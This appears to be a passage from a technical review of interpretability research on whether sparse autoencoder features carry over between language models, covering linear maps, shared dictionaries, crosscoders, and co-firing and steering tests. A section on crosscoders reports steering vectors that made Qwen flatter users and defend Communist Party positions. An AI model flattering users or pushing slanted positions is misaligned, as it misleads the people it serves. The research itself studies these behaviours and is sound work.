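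The map could be the cause. As in the earlier ten-sentence example, least squares adds some of the mushroom direction to a food direction if the two concepts occur together in the fitting text. This is plausible for Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia's most highly rated articles. Many of these are about species of fungi, and they often discuss whether the species is edible. Few of the 800 training sentences can have been about food, so two or three about mushrooms might have been enough. The words "edible" and "not poisonous" also fit an encyclopedia entry better than a recipe. This is a conjecture, but searching the 800 sentences for mushrooms would be a quick first check.

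The mushrooms could also be a false detail added by the verbalizer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that its descriptions make many false claims, though claims about a text's theme are right more often than claims about details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. A description that is right about food but wrong about mushrooms would fit the same pattern.

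They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The recurrence of mushrooms in the descriptions of two features isn't the same kind of evidence, because both features went through the same map and verbalizer, either of which could have introduced the same error twice.

To help separate the two explanations, the researcher could compute a native Gemma direction from text about many kinds of food and run Gemma's verbalizer on it several times, since the output varies between runs. If mushrooms kept appearing, the verbalizer would be the likelier cause, but if they appeared only for the carried directions, the map would be.

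### Too few sentences for the map

Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584, but 800 centred sentences span at most 799 dimensions. Ridge regression discards any component outside that span, so a random direction would keep about 22% of its squared length. SAE features for topics that Wikipedia covers well probably keep more than that, while features for computer code or casual conversation may keep less.

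The descriptions can't reveal this loss because the verbalizer rescales every vector to a fixed length before processing it. A feature that the map has shrunk to almost nothing therefore has the same input strength as an intact one.

The shortage of sentences may also explain why a Procrustes map did worse. Its descriptions still looked good, but their similarity scores were significantly lower, and the author had no explanation. A rotation would turn the part of a direction that the sentences don't cover into noise, and for a random direction that part is about 78% of the squared length. With ridge, the verbalizer receives only the part that the sentences cover.

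Nobody has tested this inference, and the cause could also be the uneven stretching that gave ridge most of its advantage in Murphy and Brostow's tests. Refitting both maps on 50,000 sentences would help decide between the two explanations. If the rotation then did as well as ridge, the small sample was probably the main problem.

The cosine between predicted and actual activations on the held-out sentences was 0.868, which the author took as a sign of solid alignment. But the post doesn't mention centring, so much of that score may come from Gemma's average activation. The lift is much better evidence that the map works.

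### What co-firing and steering would add

Different features can receive matching descriptions. For example, Gemma might have one feature that fires on lists of ingredients, another that fires on the word "recipe" even in "a recipe for disaster", and a third that makes cooking verbs more likely as the next word. A verbalizer might describe all three as recipe instructions. The embeddings of those descriptions would then be nearly identical, although the features differ in where they fire or what they do.

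The experiment also carried only decoder directions, so it didn't test whether the encoder directions still detect anything. A good description doesn't show that Gemma itself would respond to the carried direction, because the verbalizer is a retrained copy of Gemma that receives the vector before its first layer, in place of a token's embedding. In steering, the direction would enter the original model at layer 41, and only the later layers could act on it.

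Directions produced with NLAs can steer a model, but not reliably. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation partway through a rhyming couplet and edited it to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit. They turned both versions into vectors with the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

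A co-firing test on the same 45 features would need a second map, from Gemma back to Qwen, to carry the encoder directions. The 800 sentences cover at most 15% of Gemma's 5,376 dimensions, so the researcher would first have to collect far more text. Scoring every carried feature on every other feature's text would show whether "food preparation" and "food and recipes" are still distinguishable.

The same test could settle much of the mushroom question if it included texts about mushrooms growing in a forest, with no mention of eating them. The test should also score the carried decoder direction on these texts, because a map can add unrelated content to the decoder direction without adding any to the encoder direction. If the carried decoder direction scored forest mushrooms well above other plants, and a native food direction didn't, the map would have added mushrooms to the feature. If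 both directions gave the two kinds of text similar scores, the verbalizer would be the more likely source of the mushrooms.

For the steering test, the researcher would add each carried decoder direction to Gemma at layer 41 while the model continued neutral prompts, then count mentions of food, and of mushrooms specifically. The other 44 carried features would serve as controls. The test would also need a native food direction, because layer 41 may be too late for any direction to steer well, just as a late layer of LLaMA was too late to steer truthfulness well.

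## One dictionary trained for several models

Most of the experiments so far use a map to transfer a direction from one model to another. Researchers can also train an SAE on each model and look for features that fire on the same text, or train one dictionary for several models from the start. These methods help show whether a feature seems to change between models because the models represent the concept differently or because their SAEs divided similar activations differently.

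### Pairing features by correlated firing

Lan and colleagues' hypothesis was one reason to expect the Qwen-to-Gemma map to work. They compared separately trained SAEs from pairs of related models. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature of one SAE with the feature of the other whose activations correlated with it most. They discarded features that fired mainly on punctuation, spaces or padding. They also discarded pairs whose most strongly activating tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained.

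They used these pairs to test whether features keep the same positions relative to one another in both models, comparing the two sets of decoder directions with two scores. SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) reduces each set to its main axes of variation, finds the combinations of axes that correlate most strongly between the models, and averages their correlations. RSA (representational similarity analysis) measures the distances between all the features within each model and computes the rank correlation between the two sets of distances.

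For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings. SVCCA can be high even if one space is a stretched version of the other, so 0.70 suggests that a good linear map exists between the paired features. RSA compares distances between features, so it comes closer to testing whether they keep the same relative positions, and it shows much weaker agreement. This may be partly because most decoder directions are nearly perpendicular, which makes their distances almost equal and the ranking of those distances noisy.

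Features on the same subject often matched well across models. In Pythia-70M and 160M, 24 paired features for emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs. But 21 features for countries in two generations of Gemma scored only 0.39, which wasn't significantly above the 0.17 for shuffled pairs.

These scores come from the best-matching 20% of pairs, and the filters had already required some agreement in meaning. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens, so a rare feature's best match among 16,384 candidates could easily be a coincidence. The method also requires models with the same tokenizer, which rules out most pairs of models from different families.

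### Disagreement within a single model

A feature without a partner may still exist in the other model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

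Two SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 features each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each SAE's features still had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features have clear meanings. One fires on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations. Its closest available partner in the second SAE has a cosine of only 0.10 with it and fires on word fragments. If the second SAE had come from another model, a researcher might have concluded that the other model lacked the feature.

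More training increased the overlap between SAEs, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs that penalise the total activation overlapped more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. The criterion is strict, because a feature counts as unmatched if the other SAE has split it into several narrower ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

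They also learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. They suspect this is why another study found good matches between SAEs on adjacent layers. This makes the similar explanation for McCann's matching decoder directions more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

### How SharedSAE works

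In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) avoid the pairing problem by training one dictionary for four models from different families with different tokenizers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The dictionary has 32,768 features and works on a layer about 85% of the way through each model.

The first step is to align the text across the four tokenizers. A program extends each model's window of tokens until all four windows contain the same text, then records each model's activation at the last token of its window. In 93% of cases, every window was a single token.

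Each model has its own encoder, which scores all 32,768 features, and its own decoder. Feature 500 therefore has a separate encoder and decoder direction in each model, but the training tries to give it the same meaning in all of them. If $a_m$ is the list of scores from model $m$, with negative scores set to zero, the active features are

$$I = \text{the 128 largest entries of } \sum_m \frac{a_m}{\lVert a_m \rVert}$$

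Dividing by the length of each list gives the models similar influence. Without this step, Gemma's much larger activations accounted for 93% of the total in a smaller test.

Training optimizes each model's active features to reconstruct that model's own activation and, after a change of scale, the activations of the other three. In half of the training steps, the active features for all four models are selected using the scores from one randomly chosen model. This prepares the dictionary for ordinary use, when only one model is running and the others' scores aren't available. When features were selected using one model's scores, SharedSAE explained 80% of the variance in the activations on average, compared with 83% for a separate SAE on each model.

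### Why joint selection guarantees co-firing

Selecting features by their summed scores gives all four models the same list of active features, so a co-firing test would be circular. Suppose a chess feature has a high score in Qwen and a score barely above zero in Llama. Its summed score can still be high enough to put it on the list, and it then counts as firing in both models.

Correlating how strongly the features fire doesn't solve the problem. Suppose joint selection makes a feature fire on the same 1% of tokens in two models, with an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on those tokens. Even if the two models' strengths on those tokens are unrelated, the correlation over all tokens is about 0.80, because the feature is zero in both models on the other 99%.

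Ognev and colleagues therefore also selected each model's features separately instead of jointly. The median correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.785 for SharedSAE, but from 0.94 to zero for SPARC, an earlier method that trains only with joint selection. SPARC's models still agreed on about 7,600 common features. The zero median comes mostly from rarer features, where joint selection had hidden the models' disagreement.

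The figure of 0.785 partly reflects the training, which required features from one model to help reconstruct the other models' activations and so pushed the encoders towards agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing that requirement lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The result is good evidence that all four models contain the information needed to detect most of these features, but it doesn't show that SAEs trained separately would have found the same ones.

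### The ceiling set by a single model

For comparison, Ognev and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each model and matched each feature to the feature in another model's SAE whose activations correlated most with its own. The median correlation was 0.44. When they did the same with two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different random seeds, the median was 0.770.

The second comparison uses only one model, so the shortfall from 1 must come from the SAEs. Even if two models represented everything identically, their separately trained SAEs would still disagree about as much as two SAEs on one model do. This makes 0.770 a practical ceiling, and the cross-model result of 0.44 should be judged against it rather than against 1. The ceiling is approximate because it comes from one pair of SAEs on one model. It rises to 0.871 if only features that are each other's best match count.

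SharedSAE can exceed this ceiling because it uses only one dictionary, so differences between dictionaries can't lower its score. Its 0.785 doesn't mean that features match more closely across four different models than across two dictionaries trained on the same model.

The ceiling doesn't apply to a carried feature either. The source SAE alone defines when the feature should fire, so a perfect map would reproduce its firing pattern with a correlation of 1. For the same reason, the ceiling doesn't apply to McCann's firing correlations between Pythia seeds.

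### A ridge map against the shared dictionary

Ognev and colleagues also fitted ridge maps between the models' raw activations, using 1.7 million aligned positions. On average, the maps explained 0.610 of the variance in the target model's activations, compared with 0.726 when the target's decoder rebuilt them from another model's features. The shared dictionary did better for all 12 source-target pairs.

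The comparison probably favours the shared dictionary, because its results for rebuilding one model from another depend on information from the target that a ridge map is not given. These results generally use joint selection, so the target partly determines which features are active. They also use the target's own scores to set the overall scale. In the earlier version of the experiment, replacing that scale with a fixed one lowered the explained variance from 0.602 to 0.545.

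In a stricter test, the source model alone determined which features were used, and the scale was fixed in advance. Replacing the target's activations with their average raises its prediction error. Activations rebuilt from the source's features avoided 94% of that increase, compared with 95 to 97% for activations rebuilt from the target's own features. Information therefore transfers well between the models, but the paper gives no equivalent figure for the ridge map.

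A second experiment with ridge maps is closer to carrying features between models. Ognev and colleagues trained a dictionary on three of their four models, leaving out Gemma, and then added Gemma in two ways. In the first, they trained a new encoder and decoder for Gemma while keeping the dictionary fixed. In the second, they used a ridge map to turn Gemma's activations into Qwen3's and applied Qwen3's encoder, which is equivalent to carrying every encoder direction, with its offset, by the rule described earlier. They then used both methods to add Qwen3.5-2B, a newer model with a different architecture, to a dictionary trained on all four original models.

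| Model added | Method | Median firing correlation | Explained variance relative to its own SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | New encoder and decoder | 0.785 | 98% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ridge map to Qwen3 | 0.722 | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | New encoder and decoder | 0.784 | 97% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Ridge map to Qwen3 | 0.757 | 67% |

The ridge map kept 92% of the firing correlation for Gemma and 97% for Qwen3.5, even though the correlations exclude Qwen3, the model at the other end of the map. A Procrustes map did worse. The ridge result is some of the best available evidence that a linear map between models from different families can preserve the firing patterns of thousands of dictionary features.

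However, training had already selected these features for working in several models, so features from an ordinary SAE may be harder to transfer between models. The loss was also much larger when Qwen3's decoder and a map in the other direction reconstructed the activation.

### Do shared features have the same effect?

To compare the features' effects across models, Ognev and colleagues chose 280 features, most of them because they fired similarly across models and responded to more than a single word. For each feature, they added each model's own decoder direction to that model's activations and recorded the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, compared with 0.00 when the features didn't match.

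This agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Comparing exact strings understates it, because models can express the same concept with different tokens. A feature for geological layers raised the scores of the English words "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and of their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But some features raised the scores of unrelated word fragments in every model.

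They then steered all four models with 12 labelled features, setting the dose relative to how strongly each feature normally fires in that model. Language models judged the resulting texts in random order, with the conditions hidden. At a dose of 1, the share of texts containing the concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points and the texts stayed about as coherent as before. At a dose of 2, the share rose by 30 to 42 points, but coherence fell noticeably. Directions for random features, scaled to the same length, changed the share by at most 4 points.

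Features for geological layers and for text in capital letters steered all four models. Those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Features that detect month names, large quantities or the years in citations didn't steer any model at any dose.

The last result isn't evidence against shared identity, because a month-name detector that has no steering effect in any of the four models behaves the same way in all of them.

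The experiment used decoder directions trained separately for each model, so it didn't test whether a map would preserve the effects. It also used hand-labelled features that were likely to be shared. Across a wider set of labelled features, scores for each feature's influence on the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues reasonably call the agreement between effects partial.

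### Testing whether a feature belongs to one model

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for differences between models instead. A crosscoder is also a single dictionary with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. Training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the total error more than a feature that helps with only one model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some features for each model and prevented those features from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. They trained this version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

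To check whether a reserved feature was exclusive to one model, they mapped its decoder direction into the other model with the same kind of affine map that Chen and colleagues had used. They then steered the source model with the original direction and the target model with the mapped one. Another language model rated how similar the effects were, from 1 (different) to 5 (identical). The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a score of 5 means that the effects were rated as different.

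Reserved features often scored 5. In an ordinary crosscoder, many features that appeared to belong mostly to one model scored close to 1, which means the map carried their effects well. This is evidence that a linear map can preserve the steering effects of dictionary features between model families. But Jiralerspong and Bricken tested only features that steered clearly in their own model, and they report score distributions but not the share of features that transferred.

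One of Qwen's reserved features controls how closely the model's answers follow Chinese Communist Party positions. Steering it in one direction made Qwen defend those positions, while steering it in the other led to a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. One of Llama's features controls claims of American superiority. Both features had the highest exclusivity score, and each had almost no effect in the other model. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the American superiority feature appeared in only two.

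A high exclusivity score could also mean that the map failed. By this measure, Chen and colleagues' steering vector for Czech would look exclusive to the smaller Gemma model, even though the larger one has its own working Czech vector. Steering Llama with a native direction for support of the Communist Party would help to distinguish a failed map from an exclusive feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an exclusive feature reflects a difference in representation, and that the other model may still have learned the concept.

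They also used the shared part of the dictionary to transfer a steering vector for flattery from Llama to Qwen. They had computed this vector without the crosscoder. They found the features whose Llama directions were most similar to it and took a weighted average of the corresponding Qwen directions. The resulting vector caused Qwen to flatter users in much the same way. This is a useful alternative to a map, but the evidence is mainly examples of steered text for three personality traits.

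### Reusing labels through a map

In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) tried to reuse the labels from one SAE in other models. The SAE had 16,384 labelled features from Gemma-2-2B, and the other models were three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Their map connects the SAE's features to individual neurons in Llama, rather than one model's residual stream to the other's. They fitted it on 500,000 short texts, using the highest activation of each feature and neuron in each text.

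They then tested how well 100 randomly chosen features detected the same texts in the base version of Llama. With a Procrustes map, the average AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the layer, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 for linear regression. Average precision, which is higher when true positives rank near the top, was 0.39 to 0.49 for Procrustes, 0.14 to 0.17 for regression and 0.046 for a random ranking. This is direct evidence that single SAE features co-fire across model families, but the carried features would still raise many false alarms if used as monitors.

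Puri and colleagues use one mapped vector for both detection and steering, which suits a rotation but not a regression map. This may be why regression did worse here, even though ridge beat Procrustes in the SharedSAE experiment. Mapping the detectors by their own rule would test regression more fairly.

The steering evidence is less specific. Steering with single features often made Llama repeat itself, so Puri and colleagues combined several related features for each of ten concepts. At layer 30 of the base model, steering with the Procrustes directions produced 33% of the largest possible increase in texts about the concept, compared with 4% for random directions. At the layers they tested between 3 and 25, the figure never exceeded 9%.

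Llama has 32 layers, so the successful intervention was near the end of the model, where it may mainly have raised the scores of words related to the concept. Puri and colleagues also took the best result from several intervention strengths without reporting whether the text stayed coherent. A set of features for London might make Llama mention London more often even if none of them, used alone, has kept its original effect.

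## What a positive or a negative result would show

If a feature still detects its concept after being mapped to another model but can't steer that model, the map may not be the cause, because many SAE features can't steer even the model they came from. It helps to know how often features detect a concept without steering within a single model before interpreting a cross-model result.

### Firing and steering within one model

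Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured an input score and an output score for 100 randomly chosen features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, a total of 6,800. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how probable the best-ranked token on the list became.

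Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. One feature from layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school". A feature from layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about hair.

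The input score is a narrow measure of firing, however. A feature that fires on one word and promotes the next, like the "pone" feature that promotes a full stop, would score zero even though its trigger is clear. The output score has better support, because it predicts steering on a separate benchmark. On AXBENCH, dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 out of 2 at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The paper's advertised two- to threefold gain appears to use the lower scores reported by Wu and colleagues as its baseline, so part of it comes from other differences in set-up.

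How selectively a feature fires is also a poor guide to its effect. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Munigety trained an SAE on 2,000 such prompts and picked ten features that fired between 5 and 322 times as strongly when a particular name was the answer as when it was the repeated name. Removing a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.30 to 1.16 logits (the raw scores behind its predictions), and this drop tended to be smaller for the more selective features (correlation −0.56).

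With only ten features, a correlation that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. It also depends entirely on the three most selective features. Among the other seven, the published figures give a correlation of +0.49. So the data don't establish that selective features matter less.

Munigety's second result is more informative. After the prompts were reworded, the features still detected their names with an AUROC of 1.00, but the average effect of removing them fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. The detection test was easy, since the negative prompts didn't contain the name. But the features' activations fell by only 10 to 20%, so weaker firing can hardly explain why removing them had only about half the effect.

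Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start a translation in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. Using 98 sentences, they selected features that fired often and strongly at set points in the prompt and whose removal shifted the model's activations in a consistent direction. Twenty-two features met these criteria in all four language settings tested, such as Chinese to Japanese with Chinese instructions. They then doubled or removed each feature's activation while the model translated 862 other sentences, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality.

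Only one feature appeared to control translation. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9. Doubling also helped in all 23 settings of a wider test. The same procedure on Gemma-3-4B again produced 22 candidates and one robust feature.

Another candidate, a layer-12 feature in Gemma 3, also affected the model's output. Removing it lowered quality by 10 to 20 points, but doubling it lowered quality too, so the model depends on it for something other than switching to translation. Nguyen and colleagues varied the dose only for the two successful features, so some of the others might have worked at a different dose.

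A feature's label can also stop predicting its effect when the steering strength changes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered Qwen3-1.7B with a feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself ("as an AI, I don't have feelings"). They asked eight questions about the model's identity and sampled 12 answers to each at every strength. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5% without steering to 34.4% at a moderate strength and zero at a high one, although the label suggests that amplifying the feature should produce more of them. At the moderate strength, the model wrote about being deep in contemplation instead. They conclude that the label describes the text on which the feature normally fires, not what the feature does.

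Most of that contemplative text was poor, though. Only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave cleaner text. Across 36 answers, subtracting it reduced the share with disclaimers from 97% to 61%, as expected from its label, but unexpectedly also put every answer in the first person plural ("we"). A screen of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent switch. A label can therefore be misleading about a feature's effects, but the study gives no reason to think that most labels are.

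### The four possible outcomes

These studies found splits without using a map, so a feature carried across by a perfect map could show the same splits. The table lists the conclusion each combination of results supports and the main alternative to rule out.

| Outcome | Conclusion supported | Rival explanation | Control that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-firing and steering both succeed | The feature keeps its trigger and its measured effect in the target | The direction has shifted to a broader or neighbouring concept | Related features carried through the same map, and texts about neighbouring concepts |
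| Only co-firing succeeds | The target holds the information, and the carried encoder direction finds it | The map damaged the decoder direction, or the layer or dose is wrong | Native direction at the same layer, over a range of doses |
| Only steering succeeds | The target responds to the carried decoder direction as the source does | Any push of this size, or any direction from this map, has the effect | Random directions and other carried features at equal side effects |
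| Neither succeeds | This map doesn't carry this feature between these layers | The feature never worked in the source, or the target has no usable direction at that layer | Source feature in its own model, and a native direction in the target |

Researchers should decide before the experiment what share of the native direction's performance counts as success. Many results will fall between success and failure, as most of Sadeghi and Becker's did, and are best reported as inconclusive.

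Even when both tests succeed, they have tested two different vectors, the carried encoder direction and the carried decoder direction. The first might detect food while the second pushes the target towards restaurants. A cheap check is whether steering with the carried decoder direction raises the carried encoder's score as much as it would in the source. By the rules for carrying directions,

$$e_B \cdot d_B = e_A \cdot (M_{B \to A}\, M_{A \to B}\, d_A)$$

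which equals $e_A \cdot d_A$ if the two maps undo each other. A much lower value means that the pair no longer fits together. A matching value doesn't rule out contamination, however. In the ten-sentence example, the encoder direction (1, 0) and the decoder direction (1, 1/3) have a dot product of 1, exactly as in the source, although the decoder direction has gained a mushroom component.

If only co-firing succeeds and the target model's native direction steers well at the same layer, the carried decoder direction has missed the part that affects the output. If the native direction steers well only at an earlier layer, the test used the wrong layer. If the native direction fails at every layer, the target model may represent the concept without using it to produce the output that the test measured.

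*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows how steering can work without co-firing. Bal trained a toy model to store 32 features in eight dimensions. The model dropped ten of them and stored some of the others in pairs pointing in opposite directions, as if hot and cold were the two ends of one axis. An SAE trained on this model learned a single feature for each such axis. Because an SAE feature can't have a negative activation, it fired for "hot" and never for "cold", but subtracting its decoder direction raised the output for "cold" strongly and specifically. In the better of two SAEs, this happened to two of the 22 features that the toy model represented well.

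In a co-firing test, such a reversal would give an AUROC far below 0.5. A value of 0.05 means that the carried direction separates the texts very well but has the wrong sign, so the map still carried information. It is unclear how common such reversals are in language models. Bal tried 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, but only seven matched a feature well enough to count, and one of those features never fired on its concept.

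### Why a preserved feature might fail

A negative result often has a cause other than a real difference between the models, so the first thing to check is whether the source feature can steer its own model. About 60% of the features sampled by Arad and colleagues had an output score below 0.01. If none of those can steer, even a perfect map would steer successfully with at most about 40% of randomly drawn features.

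If the source feature and the native direction both work but the carried direction doesn't, the likely cause is a poor map. Refitting the map on more text that mentions the concept would test this. Carrying a feature with a known working counterpart would also help. The translation features that Nguyen and colleagues found in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are good candidates, since both improve translation when amplified and harm it when removed. If a map between those two layers couldn't carry one feature's effect to the other model, its failures on less familiar features would be weak evidence about the models.

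Layers can be mismatched even if they are at the same relative depth. Features change from detecting words to promoting them as depth increases, and this change can happen at different relative depths in different models. Trying several target layers solves this, as long as the researcher chooses the layer using one set of prompts and reports the result on another.

A dose that is too low or too high can hide an effect. For the translation features, the benefit usually peaked at two to three times the natural activation and then levelled off or reversed. Too high a dose can also go unnoticed. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual checks for degenerate text, which look for very short outputs and repeated words, did not flag outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. Such text would score highly on a count of concept words, so the test also needs a measure of vocabulary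 variety.

Finally, the target model's SAE may split the concept across several features. Suppose it has four perpendicular directions for fruit, vegetables, meat and bread, and the map sends the source model's food direction to an equal mixture of them, (½, ½, ½, ½). The mapped direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with each of the four. Someone looking for the single best match might conclude that the food feature was lost, even though the mapped direction detects all four kinds of food equally well.

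When a concept is spread across several features, removing one may also have little effect, because the others can make up for it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted three Qwen features connected with philosophy and consciousness. Subtracting any one of them at a moderate dose left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three at that dose produced text full of meaningless codes in seven of 72 outputs, compared with six of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. Five other sets of three features produced no such text in 360 outputs, although they did other damage. The three features therefore have a joint effect that testing them one at a time misses, but the codes indicate general breakdown rather than the loss of one concept.

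Steering may work better when related features are used together. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores isn't the best way to steer. Features whose directions are similar to that of a trained probe tend to steer about equally well, which suggests adding the fragments of a split feature to the selection. A set of carried features could then succeed where a single one fails, but this would support the label only for the set as a whole.

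### How much a success can support

Researchers can draw five conclusions from successful tests, and each needs more evidence than a single good score.

| Claim, from weakest to strongest | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The label can be reused | Co-firing on new text, including text about related concepts, and a label that is accurate in the source |
| The direction can monitor the target | A fixed threshold and few false alarms on ordinary text, where the feature is rare |
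| The direction can steer the target | An effect near the native direction's on new prompts, with equal side effects and no drift to neighbouring concepts |
| Both models compute with the same feature | Matching causes and matching uses inside the two models |
| Features are universal | The same results for random samples of features across many models and SAEs |

The order isn't strict, because a direction can steer a model without being a usable monitor. A feature with a good label may also steer poorly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured how well descriptions of each SAE's features predicted when they fired, and how well those features steered. The rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.30, so the SAE with the better descriptions also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs.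 The correlation disappeared when they used only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions. The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so the link between a single feature's label and its steering could be stronger or weaker.

To be 95% confident that a monitor raises a false alarm on fewer than one in 1,000 texts, a researcher must see no false alarms on about 3,000 independent texts. The texts should also vary in wording and genre, because a threshold set on encyclopedia articles may not hold for conversations.

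Neither test establishes that the two models compute with the same feature. Co-firing shows that the direction's score rises on the same text, but not why. Steering shows that later layers respond when someone adds the direction, but not that the model normally relies on it. Suppose two models can each tell whether a sum is even, one by checking the last digits and the other by having memorised thousands of sums. A direction for "the sum is even" could fire on the same problems in both models and push both towards answering "even". It would then pass both tests, even though the models determine whether a sum is even in different ways.

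Changing the models' internal representation of the last digits should change the direction's score in the first model but might not in the second. Removing the direction from each model during ordinary use would test whether both depend on it, and tracing which later components respond would test whether they use it in the same way. A weak effect of removal doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, because the model may have backup routes to the same answer. In Munigety's experiment, GPT-2 small still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after the removal of 15 name features.

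Universality is a claim about features and models in general, so no number of hand-picked successes can establish it. If 45 features drawn at random from one dictionary all passed both tests, the 95% confidence bound would still allow up to 6.4% of the dictionary to fail, which is about 8,400 features in a dictionary of 131,072. The evidence would be even weaker if the features were picked because they are easy to name or known to steer the model's output. One pair of models also can't represent the rest, especially if both were trained on similar text.

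### Whether identity depends on the dictionary

An SAE may not find a model's real features, so there may be no fixed identity for a map to preserve. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs recover a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. They compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on one layer of GPT-2 small.

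Completeness can be tested by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. In one experiment, adding a feature from a 1,536-feature SAE to a 768-feature SAE tended to improve reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every existing feature was below 0.7. Such features supplied information that the smaller SAE had missed. More similar features tended to make reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice.

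To test whether SAE features can be divided, researchers trained one SAE on the decoder directions of another. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. SAE training can explain this because it rewards activating fewer features. A model that represents three colors and three shapes needs only six features, but a larger SAE may learn nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates one feature instead of two.

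Researchers can test a direction mapped from the source model without a target SAE, because both tests work directly on the target's activations. This avoids the problem that two SAEs' features might not match even if the models were identical. For example, the source SAE might contain "blue" and "square" while the target's SAE contains only "blue square".

This reply answers only part of the objection, because a linear map carries sums as well as their parts:

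$$M(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}) = M d_{\text{blue}} + M d_{\text{square}}$$

If a linear map perfectly preserves the directions for "blue" and "square", it also preserves their sum, "blue square". A dictionary with two separate features and a dictionary with one combined feature would therefore both pass the test, so a positive result can't show which of them, if either, divides the activations as the models do. It supports the claim that the map preserves a direction found by a particular SAE, but not that this direction is a basic unit shared by the two models.

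The choice of SAE can also change a feature's apparent role. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features tied to a single word, because these make it easiest to tell whether two SAEs have found the same feature. They removed such features and checked the word's rank among the tokens predicted from the same layer's activations. In Gemma-3-1B, the rank stayed within about twice its original value for 91% of the features from one family of SAEs and 68% from another. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 71% and 68%, so the size of the difference depends on the model.

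The paper's most striking contrast, between LlamaScope and the other two families, is weaker evidence. LlamaScope had figures of 96 to 98%, and the abstract presents this as a difference on the same base model. But the LlamaScope results come from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, while the results for the other two families come from Gemma models, so the models could explain the gap.

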